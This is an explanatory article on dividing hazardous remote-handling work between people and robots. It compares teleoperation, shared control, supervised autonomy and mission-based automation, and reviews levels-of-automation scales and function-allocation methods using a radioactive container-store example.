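# Dividing work between people and robots in hazardous remote handling: supervised autonomy and mission-based automation

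## What is remote handling, and how can a person and a robot share it?

Remote handling means manipulating objects from a distance because they are in a place that is hazardous to people. A person stays behind a thick wall or in a distant control room while a machine reaches, grips and cuts. Much of the equipment comes from the nuclear industry, where workers use it to maintain reactors, sort radioactive waste and dismantle old plants. People use similar methods on the seabed, in space and in particle accelerator tunnels.

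People can still enter some of these places. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status, Barriers and Cost-Benefits of Robotic and Remote Systems Applications* (2023) describes workers in air-fed plastic suits dismantling equipment by hand in plutonium facilities with little gamma radiation. The workers still run some risk, and their discarded suits add to the radioactive waste. Where gamma radiation is strong, a machine may be the only option. The agency, an intergovernmental body, cites an estimate that cleaning up the United Kingdom's old nuclear sites will take about 120 years and cost £115 billion, which could rise to £220 billion. Owners of such sites have started to work together. UKAEA (2025), a project report by the UK Atomic Energy Authority, describes a joint programme with the UK's decommissioning authority and TEPCO, the company that owns the damaged Fukushima Daiichi reactors.

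The best-known example of remote maintenance is at the Joint European Torus (JET), an experimental fusion reactor in England. A five-person team in a control room replaced wall tiles and installed instruments using a manipulator on 12-metre booms (Jimenez and Burroughes, 2019, *A conceptual framework for automated maintenance of nuclear fusion power plants*). About 50 full-time staff designed, ran and maintained the system. Jimenez and Burroughes expect conditions in future fusion power plants to be much harsher, with 100 to 1,000 gray of radiation per hour even during maintenance. About 5 gray is usually fatal, so at the low end of that range a person would receive a fatal dose in roughly three minutes.

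### From tongs to robot arms

During the Second World War, workers handled radioactive material with long tongs that passed through the protective wall or the ceiling. The tongs had little reach, and in the late 1940s engineers at General Electric and at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States built better tools. Later designs followed Raymond Goertz's mechanical master-slave manipulator, developed at Argonne. The operator moves a "master" arm on the safe side of the wall, and steel wires, ribbons or chains carry each movement to a "slave" arm of the same build on the other side. These links also transmit force back, so the operator feels some of the resistance that the gripper meets. The machine has no motor or automatic control.

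In 1954 Goertz replaced the mechanical links with electric motors and signals, so the two arms no longer had to stand on either side of the same wall. Computers introduced in the 1970s could calculate the forces needed to balance the arm, which had previously required counterweights, and translate the movements of one arm into those of another with a different shape. Force sensors later gave the operator a finer sense of contact. By 2005 operators at the La Hague reprocessing plant in France were using an industrial arm that relied on a good deal of computation to follow their hand movements. The arm stopped and corrected its own motion when it pressed against something.

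In 2016–2017, a robot at the British site of Springfields used camera images to plan the path of a 6-kilowatt laser and cut contaminated metal inside a radioactive cell. The Nuclear Energy Agency believes this was the first autonomous control of a robot arm in a radioactive environment. In the same document, the agency reports that the vast majority of remote handling at nuclear sites still relied on devices much like those of the 1940s. Some newer machines are hardly easier to operate. Many rugged hydraulic robots have no joint sensors, so the operator moves each joint with a separate lever and judges from experience where the tip will go.

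### Why it is hard

Poor visibility is the most obvious difficulty. An operator may be looking through 1.6 metres of lead glass, which makes it hard to judge depth when lining up a gripper with an object. Cameras avoid the glass, but the operator has to combine several flat pictures into a mental model of the scene. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) reports the same difficulty in a field exercise with a German nuclear emergency service, where camera views were narrow, image quality was unsteady and the light changed. The operator had to steer an arm with many joints while working out what was happening around it. In one mission the team sent in a second robot to provide another viewpoint.

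Touch is even weaker. The Nuclear Energy Agency judged that force feedback was not yet good enough to replace a worker's hands in a glovebox, the sealed cabinet in which people handle dangerous material through built-in gloves. This matters even for ordinary jobs such as bolting. A bolt can enter its thread at a slight angle and jam, or a tool can overtighten it, and a camera may not show either fault. Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, therefore gave the operator live graphs of force and torque next to the camera picture.

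A command takes time to reach the robot, and the picture of its effect takes time to come back. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) treats these as separate communication delays and adds random variation over time, called jitter. If the command takes *d*₁ seconds and the feedback *d*₂, an arm moving at speed *v* travels *v*(*d*₁ + *d*₂) between an event that should make the operator stop it and the arrival of the stop command, not counting the operator's reaction time. At 10 centimetres per second and a total delay of 0.3 seconds, that is 3 centimetres.

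People compensate for delays by slowing down. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), participants drove a mobile robot under a series of delays, and the first statistically significant loss of both speed and accuracy appeared between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The threshold may well be different for a robot arm pressing on a lid. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, which is one reason for interest in giving a lunar arm higher-level commands instead of controlling it with a joystick. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) compares the two approaches.

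Nobody can walk into a highly radioactive cell to free a stuck robot arm, and a robot that breaks down there becomes an obstacle and additional waste. *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning* (2025) gives two rules of thumb from the industry: "do not make the situation worse" and "do not get stuck". These are hard to follow because old drawings often fail to match what is in the cell. The article cites an estimate that the uncertainty can reach 300% when preliminary plans are compared with the work that proved necessary. Jimenez and Burroughes conclude that in fusion plants, a person must be able to recover from any failure at least by driving the equipment remotely. Even a highly automated site would therefore need manual controls and people able to use them.

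### Four ways to share one job

In a store of radioactive waste, a robot might take a sealed container from a rack, open it and lift out the inner vessel. It would then weigh the vessel, test it for leaks, pack it back into the container, close the lid and return the container to its place. The job is repetitive, which favours automation, but a robot that stops with the vessel hanging from its gripper leaves the store in a worse state than one that stops before touching the lid. A person and a robot could divide this work in at least four ways.

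In **teleoperation**, a person directly and continuously controls the robot's movements, so the work stops when the operator stops. The operator guides the gripper to the lid, turns the lid, lifts the vessel and sets it on the scale. *Teleoperation control for robotic systems in hazardous environments* (Khedr, Le and Yang, 2025) describes teleoperation as one of the most common techniques for controlling robots from a safe distance.

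In **shared control**, the person and the robot shape the same movement at the same time. The operator might push the gripper towards the lid while the controller keeps it level and away from the rack. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a system that uses the operator's gaze and the arm's motion to estimate which object the operator is aiming for. The controller then adjusts the balance between human input and automatic motion according to how certain that estimate is.

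Under **supervised autonomy**, a remote person acts as a supervisor, who commands tasks, watches the robot carry them out, and can intervene or stop it at any time. A command might be "open the container" or "weigh the vessel". Pagliara and colleagues built their bolting system this way. The robot performs a step, and the operator checks the result before the next one starts and can switch to manual control when something goes wrong. They call this approach supervisory control and describe it as the one most commonly adopted where large scientific facilities automate parts of their maintenance.

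In **mission-based automation**, the person approves a complete mission and its limits, and the robot carries it out without step-by-step oversight. For the container store, the supervisor would approve the list of containers, the permitted gripping force, the acceptable ranges of weights and leak rates, and what the robot must do when a reading falls outside them. The robot works through the list, perhaps overnight, and the supervisor reads the results afterwards. During the run, *automatic guards* provide protection. These are limits or stops built into the machine that act without the supervisor.

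| Arrangement | Who plans? | Who moves the arm? | Who watches? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The person | The person | The person | The person; automatic guards |
| Shared control | Mainly the person | The person and the robot together | The person | The person; automatic guards |
| Supervised autonomy | The person chooses tasks; the robot plans movements | The robot | The person, throughout | The person at any time; automatic guards |
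| Mission-based automation | The person approves the mission and limits; the robot plans within them | The robot | The robot's sensors; no person follows each step | Automatic guards; the person at most by ending the mission |

### The words are not settled

Engineers use these terms inconsistently enough to mislead. "Teleoperation" can mean more than direct control. Murphy (2019), in *Introduction to AI Robotics*, includes arrangements in which the person delegates tasks to the robot, and *Tele-Traversability* (2026), on driving robots across rough ground, describes supervised autonomy as the highest level of teleoperation. Shared control is also called semi-autonomy, shared autonomy and shared teleoperation. Some engineers also apply the term to systems that switch between manual and automatic modes, which the Nuclear Energy Agency classes separately as "variable control". The distinction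 is worth keeping because taking turns with a robot is different from steering together with it. Below, *variable autonomy* refers to arrangements in which the level of automation can change during a task.

"Supervised autonomy" varies most in meaning. In the European *Robotics 2020 Multi-Annual Roadmap* (2015), a planning document for research funding, it describes a robot that can carry out a task in most conditions and recognise when it needs a person's input. This gives the robot much of the responsibility for noticing trouble, whereas the definition above gives it to the supervisor. A real system may need both the robot and the supervisor to notice trouble. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), which examined how operators with different levels of experience supervised remote robots, supports interventions that the person starts as well as requests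 for help from the robot.

Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, goes much further and argues that in real applications "autonomy is always supervised", because experts always check dangerous work. Li's lowest level is a robot that adjusts itself to a state set by a person, as cruise control holds a car's speed. The highest is a robot that is as reliable as a human expert and consults people when it judges this necessary. The argument has some merit, since someone is responsible for every industrial robot. But if "supervised autonomy" covers both of these machines, it covers almost every robot in use, and a plant manager can no longer tell from the term whether anyone has to watch the screen.

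"Mission-based automation" has no settled definition. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists an underwater inspection vehicle that has both "mission autonomy" and a human role that is "supervisory at mission-level". At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, Ramirez Fuente also combined mission autonomy with supervision, developing "mission-level autonomy" for a robot that surveys radiation in an accelerator tunnel, under a "supervised" program that manages the mission. Inbolt's *Motion-Based vs. Mission-Based Industrial Robotics*, a vendor's article, uses "mission-based" for factory robots that don't require manufacturers to arrange the whole production line around them. This usage concerns flexibility and has little to do with oversight.

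The closest match in nuclear work is "unsupervised automation", Jimenez and Burroughes's term for a robot carrying out planned and validated tasks without an operator directly monitoring it. They would still have people decide which maintenance to do, and how and when to do it, at least in the first fusion power plants.

### How much to command, and whether to intervene

Much of the confusion comes from not separating how much work the person assigns in a single command from whether the person can intervene while the robot does that work.

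Calling a robot "autonomous" is informative only if the task is named, and that task can be anything from a single grip to a night's work. Jimenez and Burroughes call a system automated if it can manage the uncertainty in a given task without human input while carrying it out. A robot may therefore be fully automated for "grip this object" and still need a person for "sort these items into boxes by colour", which includes gripping. In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) make a related point about warships. They describe freedom from human control in terms of time and scope, and note that an automated process starts and ends within a larger task.

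Time and scope do not determine whether a person can step in. Jimenez and Burroughes describe two arrangements in which the robot executes the same kind of planned, validated task, and the only difference they state is whether operators monitor it directly. Scales of automation often combine scope and supervision in one ranking, where higher levels mean both larger tasks and less supervision.

The amount of work ordered in one command can vary independently of the supervisor's chance to intervene. In the container store, a supervisor could order the whole inspection with one command and then watch every movement with a hand on the stop button, which is supervised autonomy with a large unit of work. The supervisor could also leave the room after ordering the robot to lift one lid, or send that command over a link so slow that the lid is off before the first picture arrives. In both cases the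 unit of work is small, but the supervisor has no chance to intervene. A site that moves from watched single tasks to unattended missions changes both the size of the command and the supervision at once. If it then drops more or fewer vessels, no one can tell from the record alone whether the cause was the longer command or the missing supervisor.

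## What do the levels of automation measure?

The best-known scale of automation comes from research on remote handling. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and manipulators from a distance, and ranked ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. A *level of automation* ranks or describes how much of a function the machine performs and how much the person does. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, presents the list as a response to the view, common at the time, that a system was either automated or not, and adds that the original report never offered it as guidance for design.

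### Ten levels for one decision

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. In slightly plainer words, the levels are:

1. The person does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
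6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action and then carries it out.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The wording varies between publications. On PetroWiki, an online encyclopaedia for the oil industry, the person at level 1 does the whole task "except for actual operation by machine". A motorised arm under joystick control clearly fits that description, but whether such an arm gives the operator no help is debatable. The 1978 version also had more parts. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) reports that Sheridan and Verplank built their levels by assigning five verbs ("gets",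 "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells") to either the person or the computer. Each level therefore described who does what, and its number showed only its place in the list.

In the container store, the level of automation depends on which decision is being rated. Under supervised autonomy, the supervisor might decide unaided that the robot should open container 14, which puts the choice of task at level 1. The robot then plans how to reach and turn the lid, and moves without waiting for approval while a screen shows the movement. Its control of the movement is closest to level 7. If the software instead displays a proposed next task and waits for the supervisor to click, the choice of task moves to level 5.

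Mission-based automation falls at much the same levels. Planning software proposes the night's work and the supervisor approves it, which is level 5. The robot then makes its movements during the night without further approval, which is level 7 if the supervisor automatically gets a report in the morning and level 8 if the supervisor has to ask for it.

Suppose the mission covers 40 containers, and each inspection has eight steps, from taking the container off the rack to putting it back. A supervisor who approves the whole mission gives one approval for 320 steps, while a supervisor who approves each proposed step gives 320 approvals for the same work. Both arrangements are at level 5, because the scale ranks how a suggestion becomes an action and does not measure how much work the suggestion covers.

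### Consent and veto

Level 5 requires *consent*, so the robot may not start until the person approves. Level 6 allows a *veto*, so the robot starts when the time runs out unless the person refuses. The two can look almost identical as long as the supervisor is paying attention and answers promptly. If nobody answers, because the supervisor is busy or the link has failed, a level 5 robot stays where it is and a level 6 robot goes ahead.

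Inagaki places the limit of human authority between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5 the person has the final say, and from level 6 upwards the system breaks the principle that a human operator should always have it. Inagaki's level 4 example is the aircraft traffic collision system. When it detects another aircraft on a dangerous course, it advises the pilots to climb, for instance, but it cannot move the aircraft. Pilots should respond within five seconds but may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong. The level 6 example is an automatic system on combat aircraft. It gives a "pull-up" warning before a collision with the ground and takes control if the pilot does not react, since waiting for consent would be useless if the pilot had lost consciousness.

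A stationary robot is usually safer than a moving one, but not always. If the robot in the container store needs consent to continue while the inner vessel is hanging from its gripper, and the supervisor is away from the desk, the vessel is left hanging, which the site wants to avoid. It makes more sense to require consent before the robot touches the lid and then let it continue until the vessel is resting on the scale.

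A veto also has to arrive in time. Suppose the robot announces an action and waits *T* seconds before acting. The announcement takes *d*₂ seconds to reach the supervisor and a veto takes *d*₁ seconds to return, so the supervisor has *T* − (*d*₁ + *d*₂) seconds to read the announcement, understand it and respond. With a five-second wait and the 2.6-second round trip to the Moon, the supervisor has 2.4 seconds. Few people could judge an unfamiliar manipulation plan in that time, but the robot is still at level 6.

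Under supervised autonomy, the supervisor can also veto an action during execution by stopping the robot. None of the ten levels describes this. The veto at level 6 comes before execution, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. Two robots at level 7 can therefore differ in whether anyone has a working stop button. A stop button is less useful for actions that can't be undone, so consent matters most for those. A robot stopped halfway through unscrewing a lid can screw it back on, but a laser stopped halfway through a pipe has already cut into it.

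A site can require consent for a single step in an otherwise automatic sequence. Inagaki describes a mode of the Aegis naval combat system in which weapon delivery is automatic except that an operator has to press the fire button. Similarly, a robot could inspect undamaged containers all night but need consent before opening one with a visible dent.

Waiting for an operator's consent takes time, and a simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki, which Inagaki summarises, gives some idea of the trade-off. They modelled part of the emergency procedure for a burst steam generator tube in a nuclear reactor, in which the operator or the automation has to close a valve and check that it has closed. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7 under various assumptions about how reliable the operators and the automation were. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the sequence, and level 7 gave the best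 results for mental workload. Level 6 may have been fastest because an operator with a veto can catch some errors without delaying every correct action. However, the operators were also simulated, and the software estimated their workload from a theory of how tasks compete for attention. Real operators may stop reading announcements that are nearly always correct, and would then catch fewer errors than the model suggests.

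### Who monitors, plans, chooses and acts?

A person and a computer may share some parts of a job and not others. Endsley and Kaber designed another ten-level scale around this, which they tested in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They intended it for several fields, including teleoperation, manufacturing and air traffic control. It divides control into four functions. *Monitoring* is scanning displays to see what state the system is in. *Generating* is working out possible options or strategies, *selecting* is deciding on one of them, and *implementing* is carrying it out. Kaber and Endsley assign the functions as follows:

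| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
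| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A higher number does not always mean that the computer does more of every function. From level 3 to level 4, implementing goes from the computer alone back to being shared with the person. From level 7 to level 8, the person again helps to generate options but no longer chooses between them. Anyone who ranks level 8 above level 7 assumes that selecting matters more than generating. Subtracting one level from another, or averaging the levels of several robots, would be meaningless. When Kaber and Endsley tested the levels with thirty students, the number of tasks the students dealt with did not rise steadily with the level.

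Supervised autonomy in the container store is at level 3 if the supervisor thinks of the next task, chooses it and leaves the robot to carry it out, and at level 5 if the software helps to generate the options. Level 9 is called "supervisory control", but it is further from this arrangement because the computer generates, selects and implements the options, and the person only shares the monitoring. Pagliara and colleagues also use "supervisory control" for their step-by-step bolting system, where the operator does far more. An engineer who knows only one meaning could badly misjudge how much a person does under the other.

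If the robot works out the order of the containers and chooses its own responses within the approved limits, mission-based automation is at level 10 during the run. Unlike the 1978 scale, the table has a column for monitoring, which distinguishes mission-based automation from supervised autonomy. It does so only at the extreme, because the entry "both" covers a supervisor who follows every movement as well as one who looks at the screen once an hour.

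The table has no row for a simpler mission, in which the supervisor lists the containers and chooses every step in advance, and the robot then carries out the list alone. Here the person does the generating and selecting, and the computer does the monitoring and implementing. With three possible entries for each of four functions, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, of which the table contains ten. This missing combination is close to Jimenez and Burroughes's unsupervised automation, and is one of the more likely ways for a cautious nuclear site to begin unattended work. The table fits such a mission poorly because it gives each function one owner at one time, while the person's part of the mission ends before the robot's begins.

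### A separate level for each stage

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single number with a profile, in which a designer chooses a level of automation for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A robot may measure and move automatically while a person makes all the decisions in between.

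In the container store, the weighing of a vessel passes through all four stages:

| Stage | Example | Supervised autonomy | Mission-based automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Measure the vessel's weight | The robot measures; the supervisor also watches the cameras | The robot measures |
| Analysing it | Compare the weight with the record | The robot calculates the difference; the supervisor interprets it | The robot checks the difference against the approved range |
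| Deciding | Continue, weigh again or set the vessel aside | The supervisor | The robot, by a rule that the supervisor approved |
| Acting | Move the vessel | The robot | The robot |

The clearest difference is in decision-making. Inagaki reports that a committee of the US National Research Council used the same distinction for air traffic control. The committee concluded that computers could and should do much of the work of acquiring and analysing information, but that human controllers should make the decisions, apart from some decision aids then in development. Pilots would carry out those decisions, largely through autopilots.

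High automation in the early stages can still affect who really controls a decision. Inagaki gives the example of an engine fire during take-off. The sensors may detect the fire at once, but the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft reaches, for instance, 400 feet, so that it does not distract the pilots at a critical moment. In the container store, software that hides small weight differences would similarly keep the screen readable, but the supervisor would still be formally responsible for deciding on vessels whose readings never appeared.

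The four stages distinguish supervised autonomy from mission-based automation well only when the supervisor decides what to do after each reading. If the supervisor orders the whole inspection at once and then only watches, the robot acquires, analyses, decides and acts exactly as it does on an unattended mission, so the profile of its functions is the same. This is because the stages describe work on the container, not the supervisor's work of checking the robot.

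It is also unclear who makes the decision when a robot follows a pre-approved rule. When the robot sets aside a vessel because it is 50 grams too light, the robot selects the action, but the supervisor chose the 50-gram limit the day before. It seems fair to treat the decision as the supervisor's if every vessel resembles those the supervisor set the limit for. This is less convincing when the supervisor did not foresee the situation, such as a wet vessel whose extra weight hides a loss of material.

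### From approval to notification

Many industries now use scales with five or six levels, including cars, aircraft, drones and robotic surgery. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) presents one for spacecraft that explicitly covers whole missions. In this scale, the "ground" can include automated systems as well as people.

| Level | What the spacecraft does | What the ground does |
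|---|---|---|
| 0. Basic controllability | Enters a safe mode when something goes wrong | Analyses the situation and commands all other actions |
| 1. Ground systems assistance | Also reports on its own condition and surroundings | Checks the reports and continues to command the spacecraft |
| 2. Advanced assistance | Also forecasts risks and plans responses | Initiates any response |
| 3. Partial automation | Responds to faults and risks without approval; proposes mission plans | Approves mission plans before the spacecraft acts on them |
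| 4. Full automation | Makes and carries out mission plans, then reports | Reviews decisions and actions on a regular schedule |
| 5. Autonomous | Also sets the mission's parameters; reports on request | Checks occasionally |

A spacecraft needs the ground's approval for its mission plan at level 3 but only has to notify the ground at level 4. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale this is a jump from level 5 to level 7, skipping the level at which the ground has a limited time to object. Even here, level 3 covers two different degrees of authority, because fault handling moves from approval to notification one level earlier than mission planning. A level 3 spacecraft may deal with a fault without approval but needs approval for its mission plan.

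If planning software proposes the night's inspections and the supervisor approves them, the container robot is at level 3. If the robot chooses which containers to inspect and reports in the morning, it is at level 4. This goes beyond mission-based automation, which requires a person to approve the mission. Supervised autonomy falls roughly between levels 0 and 2 when the supervisor initiates each task. It reaches level 3 if the robot proposes a whole plan and the supervisor watches the robot carry it out.

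A robot at a low level can also work unattended for a long time, because the scale separates robots that plan from robots that follow plans, whether or not anyone is watching. Baker and Phillips describe the commands for a level 1 spacecraft as a detailed sequence: go to a point, turn, take a set number of images, charge the batteries, send the data back. A spacecraft could work through such a list during a gap in communication, when nobody can intervene, and remain at level 1 because operators on the ground wrote the list. An overnight mission that a supervisor has planned down to the last movement would also be at level 1.

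Baker and Phillips intend their scale for explaining spacecraft to lawmakers, officials and the public. They acknowledge that it contains undefined terms and gives designers and builders little help. It works reasonably well for its stated purpose, but a plant manager could not rely on "level 3" to specify a robot in a contract.

### How large a command, and how long unwatched?

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticises Sheridan and Verplank's scale as one-dimensional and proposes treating human control as a separate dimension, so that a system can have high automation and high human control. An arrangement in which a supervisor orders a full inspection and stays ready to stop it would rate high on both. This is an improvement, but "human control" still covers several things. A supervisor who spends a week specifying a mission and then goes home has a great deal of control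 over the plan but almost none over its execution. Some critics would abandon levels altogether and examine how the person and the machine depend on each other.

We can also rank robots by the size of the command they receive. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) uses three modes for teams of exploring robots. In teleoperation, the operator drives. In task-level autonomy, the operator specifies tasks and the robots carry them out. In mission-level autonomy, the robots generate the tasks themselves, divide them among the team and carry them out without operator input. By this definition, even an overnight run through a fixed list of containers is task-level autonomy, because a person specified the tasks.

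Oberacker and colleagues combine the highest mode with a supervisor who can intervene, and call the whole system supervised autonomy. In a field test that imitated prospecting on the Moon, one operator was responsible for five robots. The team finished 82.3% of its assigned tasks even though one robot failed completely. The researchers report an "Autonomy Ratio" of 86% for the mission and an operator workload of 78.2%. These figures describe what happened over a whole run, which cannot be inferred from the name of a mode. They also show that an operator can be busy even when the robots are highly autonomous, at least when one person looks after five of them.

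Rules for deploying robots can attach further conditions to a level. *ARC* (2026), a proposed governance scheme, has six levels from teleoperation (A0) to open autonomy (A5), and it classifies a robot's contact with people and its surroundings separately. A robot that physically assists people may go no higher than A2, "supervised task autonomy", and must also have live supervision. The scheme lists live supervision separately even though the level's name already includes the word "supervised". The contact classes would be of little use in a sealed radioactive cell, where no person is present and the main danger is a dropped or leaking vessel.

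For the container store, a useful description would give the level for each decision and the missing quantities. At 15 minutes per container, the 40-container mission lasts ten hours. Its description might be "one approval for 320 steps, ten hours without a person watching, automatic stop above the approved gripping force". The description for supervised autonomy might be "one approval per step, a person watching throughout, manual stop at any time". A manager could then change the number of steps per approval while keeping the supervisor at the screen, to find out whether longer commands alone lead to more dropped vessels.

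## How is it decided which functions stay with the person?

A level of automation describes a division of work that someone has already chosen. *Function allocation* is the process of deciding which functions of a job go to people, which to machines and which to both. The best-known method starts from what people and machines each do well.

### Comparing strengths

In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council compared people and machines in preparation for a national air traffic control system. The result is known as Fitts's list, after the psychologist Paul Fitts. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, reproduce it. In slightly plainer words, it reads:

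| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light and sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
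| Inductive reasoning, from cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

For the container store, the list suggests a plausible initial division of work. The robot turns lids and carries vessels, which is repetitive and needs steady force, and a person decides what to do with a container unlike any other. Some of the list's entries are out of date. People would now trust a database over an operator's memory for the weights of several thousand vessels, and Dickerson and colleagues note that AI matches or exceeds people at some tasks once considered uniquely human.

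The list compares a machine with a person, but in remote handling the supervisor has only limited sight and touch. Even a supervisor with good eyesight can't see a crack that the camera doesn't show. The robot should therefore be compared with a person using a particular set of screens and controls, and a better camera can change the result.

*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) cites Dekker and Woods, who argued that such lists lead engineers to look for points where a machine can replace a person. Reading that machines are faster and more consistent gives an engineer a reason to automate a task, but no information about how the person and the machine would work together afterwards.

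### Automating whatever can be automated

Engineers often skip the comparison, automate every function they can and leave the rest to people. This is known as the leftover principle. Cummings writes that the predominant view in engineering is to automate as much as possible, and that many control engineers see the person as a mere disturbance in the system.

The approach can work very well in predictable conditions. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a two-armed robot drill into a concrete plate in a laboratory mock-up of a building façade. The robot succeeded in 96 of 100 trials when it ran alone on a fixed program. Ten novice operators succeeded in 82% of trials when they shared the work with the robot, and in 53% when they controlled the arms themselves with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. Experienced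 operators might have narrowed the gap.

Whether drilling can be automated depends on the conditions as well as on the robot. When the researchers then covered a quarter of the target area, the robot alone still did better than the shared arrangement, at 91% against 81%. With half the area covered, the robot alone fell to 56%, while the shared arrangement was at 77%. With three quarters covered, the figures were 33% and 73%. In the shared arrangement, the operators could reinterpret the scene, correct the drill's position and try again.

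The leftover principle can also leave the person with difficult tasks and little practice. Suppose the container robot can open every lid except those that jam, and one lid in 500 jams. At 40 containers a night, the supervisor has to free a lid about once every twelve or thirteen nights and never opens an easy one. People have no special talent for freeing jammed lids through a remote gripper, and they get the task only because the robot can't do it. Many of the publications that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed warn against automating every task that a machine can do, partly because operators lose their skills.

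### Procedures for nuclear plants

As nuclear plants grew more complex, their designers needed a more systematic method. In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published two reports on function allocation, and one of them is still the main technical basis for the guidance on reviewing how new designs divide the work. Dickerson and colleagues, who work for the commission, describe how designers first identify the functions that the plant needs to reach its goals. The designers then assign each function to people, machines or both, according to what can perform it reliably, and revise the assignment as the design develops.

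Designers start with two questions: whether complete automation is mandatory, for instance for safety, and whether it is achievable. The answer to both is rarely yes, so people and machines end up sharing most jobs. Designers can ask the same questions about single functions. In the container store, limiting the gripping force has to be automatic, because a stop command from the supervisor could arrive after the gripper had crushed the vessel. Opening a badly dented container has to stay with a person if the robot can't do it. The robot can weigh a vessel but doesn't have to, so designers have to use their judgement for functions like this.

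Dickerson and colleagues wanted to know whether better methods had appeared since 1983. They screened 8,729 publications and kept 123. About 39% were qualitative: they described criteria for dividing work but didn't base the division on measurements. Another 24% were quantitative, 27% combined the two approaches, and the rest had no clear type. The quantitative methods were not significantly newer than the qualitative ones. These shares are rough because the team left out the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 publications, even for central topics such as function allocation, and relied on reference lists to recover what it had missed.

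One quantitative method divides the assembly of a device between a person and a robot. An algorithm first assigns tasks based on their estimated demands. It then tracks the person's speed and errors, and gives the robot more tasks if the person slows down or makes too many mistakes.

Methods like this need data on how well people perform, which have long been scarce. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that Fitts and colleagues had already seen the need for a research programme to produce such data. Nearly 35 years later, Price (1985) found a "general weakness of applicability" in allocation methods because they assumed data that designers did not have. Dickerson and colleagues propose simplified control-room simulators, in which many non-experts can cheaply try out different divisions of work. Such simulators mainly cover tasks that depend on practised skills or fixed rules, which is a serious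 limit because designers often keep a person in the system for situations that no rule covers.

The publications in the review largely agree that decisions should stay with people and that automation should be moderate, at levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But Inagaki places the limit of human authority between these two levels, so the advice does not settle whether people keep final authority. The scale also does not measure how much work one command covers, so the advice gives no reason to prefer supervised autonomy or mission-based automation.

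Dickerson and colleagues make a more useful proposal. They suggest listing all the necessary actions before assuming who or what will perform them, and then allocating them across people, AI, active safety systems and passive features. For example, when a steam generator tube bursts in a reactor, the reactor normally shuts down automatically, with the operator as a backup. The operator then isolates the damaged steam generator, while natural circulation of the water cools the core. In the container store, a spring could hold the gripper closed when the power fails, which neither the supervisor nor the software could do in time. But according to the review, maintenance errors can disable passive features, so someone has to fit the spring correctly and inspect it.

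### How the parties depend on each other

If designers assign gripping the vessel to the robot and the decision to lift it to the supervisor, the supervisor needs to see the grip and the robot needs to wait for an answer, but the assignment includes neither requirement. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, argue that dividing and allocating tasks misses this coordination, which they consider the core of joint work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, had already put interdependence at the centre of their approach, *coactive design*.

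They distinguish hard dependencies from soft ones. A dependency is *hard* if one party lacks something the job requires and the other has to supply it. It is *soft* if a party could manage alone but would work faster or more reliably with help. To support either kind, designers have to make each party's relevant state visible to the other (*observability*), make its actions foreseeable enough to rely on (*predictability*) and let each party influence what the other does (*directability*).

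Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition in which 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot with a network delay of at least half a second. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. The team recorded a successful grasp and lift and had the robot replay the recording as a script. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not verify its grip and the operator had no chance to check it during the replay. Replaying the script one step at a time let the operator check the grip, but after an error the team still had to abandon the script and record a new one. The team solved this by also letting the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

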